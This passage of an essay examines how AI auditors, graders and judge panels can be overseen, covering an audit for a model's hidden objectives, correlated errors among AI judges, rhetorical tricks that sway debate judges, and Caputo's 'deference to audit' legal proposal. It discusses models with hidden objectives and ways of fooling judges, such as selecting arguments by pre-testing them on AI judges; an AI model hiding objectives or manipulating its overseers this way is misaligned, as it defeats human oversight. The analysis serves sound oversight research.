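4. The chain has to end somewhere, and if it ends with a machine that nobody has checked, everyone is taking its verdict on trust.
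5. So a person has to be at the end, and has to be able to judge what the last machine gives her.

The Haiku audit was a chain of this kind. A translator described the model's activations, Sonnet interpreted the descriptions, and Opus graded Sonnet's report. All three were Anthropic models, and the researchers checked Opus's grading on 22 reports. Even if Opus had agreed with them on all 22 at the first attempt, its true rate of disagreement could have been as high as about 13 percent. The researchers used the same reports to adjust Opus's instructions, so the eventual match is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt would have been.

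The argument gives a good reason to have a person at the end of the review process, but it doesn't show that explanations must be readable by humans. That person can judge a machine by its record on cases with known answers. Police test a sniffer dog by hiding drugs and seeing whether it finds them, and nobody needs to smell what the dog smells. A regulator could give an AI auditor 100 models, plant hidden objectives in half of them, and count its mistakes. She would need to understand the test and the results, but not the activation patterns the auditor relied on. Planted objectives may, however, be easier to detect than real ones.

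She could also use several AI reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers is wrong about 10 percent of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the cases in between. For K judges with an error rate of ε and a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, the variance in the share of judges who are wrong is

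(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

When judges are usually right, a smaller variance makes a mistaken majority less likely. Adding judges reduces the variance towards zero if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size keeps at least half the variance of a single judge. In the experiments, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 percent. Three judges that accurate would have reached about 97 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated.

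Using different models as judges can help. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges false beliefs in advance, then had the judges discuss a case after the debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones in the uniform panels, but less often in the mixed panels. Discussion after the debate did not improve the accuracy of human judges, whose best result, 65.3 percent, came from counting their separate votes weighted by confidence.

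A regulator should therefore choose reviewers from different developers and record their verdicts before they confer. Critics should also come from different developers. Most of these debate experiments used the same model for both sides, which is convenient for research but unsuitable for a real dispute. If the developer supplies both advocates, they may share a blind spot or a reason to avoid some subject.

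People can also check a random sample of an AI reviewer's verdicts. Suppose it reviews 100,000 loan refusals, and human investigators check 300 of its verdicts and find no errors. They can then be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, which could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes. Such checks work for loans because a person with enough time can determine whether a refusal followed the bank's rules. They do not work for a verdict that one particular chatbot has a hidden objective, because there is only one verdict and nobody knows the right answer. The regulator then has to rely on the auditor's record with planted objectives and on any tests of the chatbot's behaviour that can be based on the verdict.

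The person at the end of the chain is fallible too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates between AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. On average, the tricks shifted judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

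Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the trick had already changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a developer with something to hide could select its arguments the same way, by testing them on AI judges before presenting them to a regulator.

### Inspecting officials and models

Human officials have always raised a similar problem. Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when an official refuses a disability claim, nobody can check whether the reasons she gives are the ones that led her to refuse it, and she may not know herself. American courts therefore review her records and stated reasons, which makes her accountable for what she says she did.

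Caputo argues that AI systems can be inspected in ways that human brains cannot. Researchers can examine which internal features respond to an input and how information moves through the network. In principle, they could find out whether a model had considered an objection or was using a pretext. Correcting a model also affects every case it handles afterwards, while a court that corrects one biased official leaves thousands of others to carry on as before. And because AI reviewers are cheap to run, they could examine all of an agency's decisions, most of which now get no outside scrutiny.

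From this, Caputo develops a new standard for courts called "deference to audit". An agency would keep a dossier on its AI system's purpose, data, tests and changes, and have independent auditors verify that it met set standards. A court would then presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable, unless a challenger identified a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed. Caputo does not want courts to rely on the agency's explanations of its AI outputs, because the agency could make up a plausible story afterwards. But claimants should still get an individual explanation in plain language so they can notice mistakes and appeal.

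Caputo also has an answer to the regress. Courts would rely on auditors, who would rely on technical evaluations, and the results of actual decisions would test the whole chain. For example, if tribunals kept overturning a large share of an audited system's refusals, the audits would evidently be missing something. Caputo would also monitor the people in the chain, because they often defer to a machine's recommendation, and an official who never overrides the system is probably not reviewing its decisions.

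The argument is stronger on access than on understanding. Caputo accepts that current methods give limited insight into large models and calls this part of the proposal speculative. The Haiku audit supports that caution. There was definitely something to find, and the auditors could inspect the model's internals, but those with translations and no training data still failed at least 85 percent of the time.

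Deference to audits could also make a claimant's case harder, because she would have to find a flaw that professional auditors had missed. The dossier would help her expert look for one, and Caputo would let courts order companies to show that expert confidential material. Caputo would not let a system make decisions that affect people's rights if its supplier keeps it too secret for anyone to evaluate. He concedes that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the models.

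Caputo would leave choices between competing values to people, however good inspection becomes. If an agency let a model decide how many eligible claimants the agency may refuse for each false claim it stops, it would be passing off a value judgment as a technical result.
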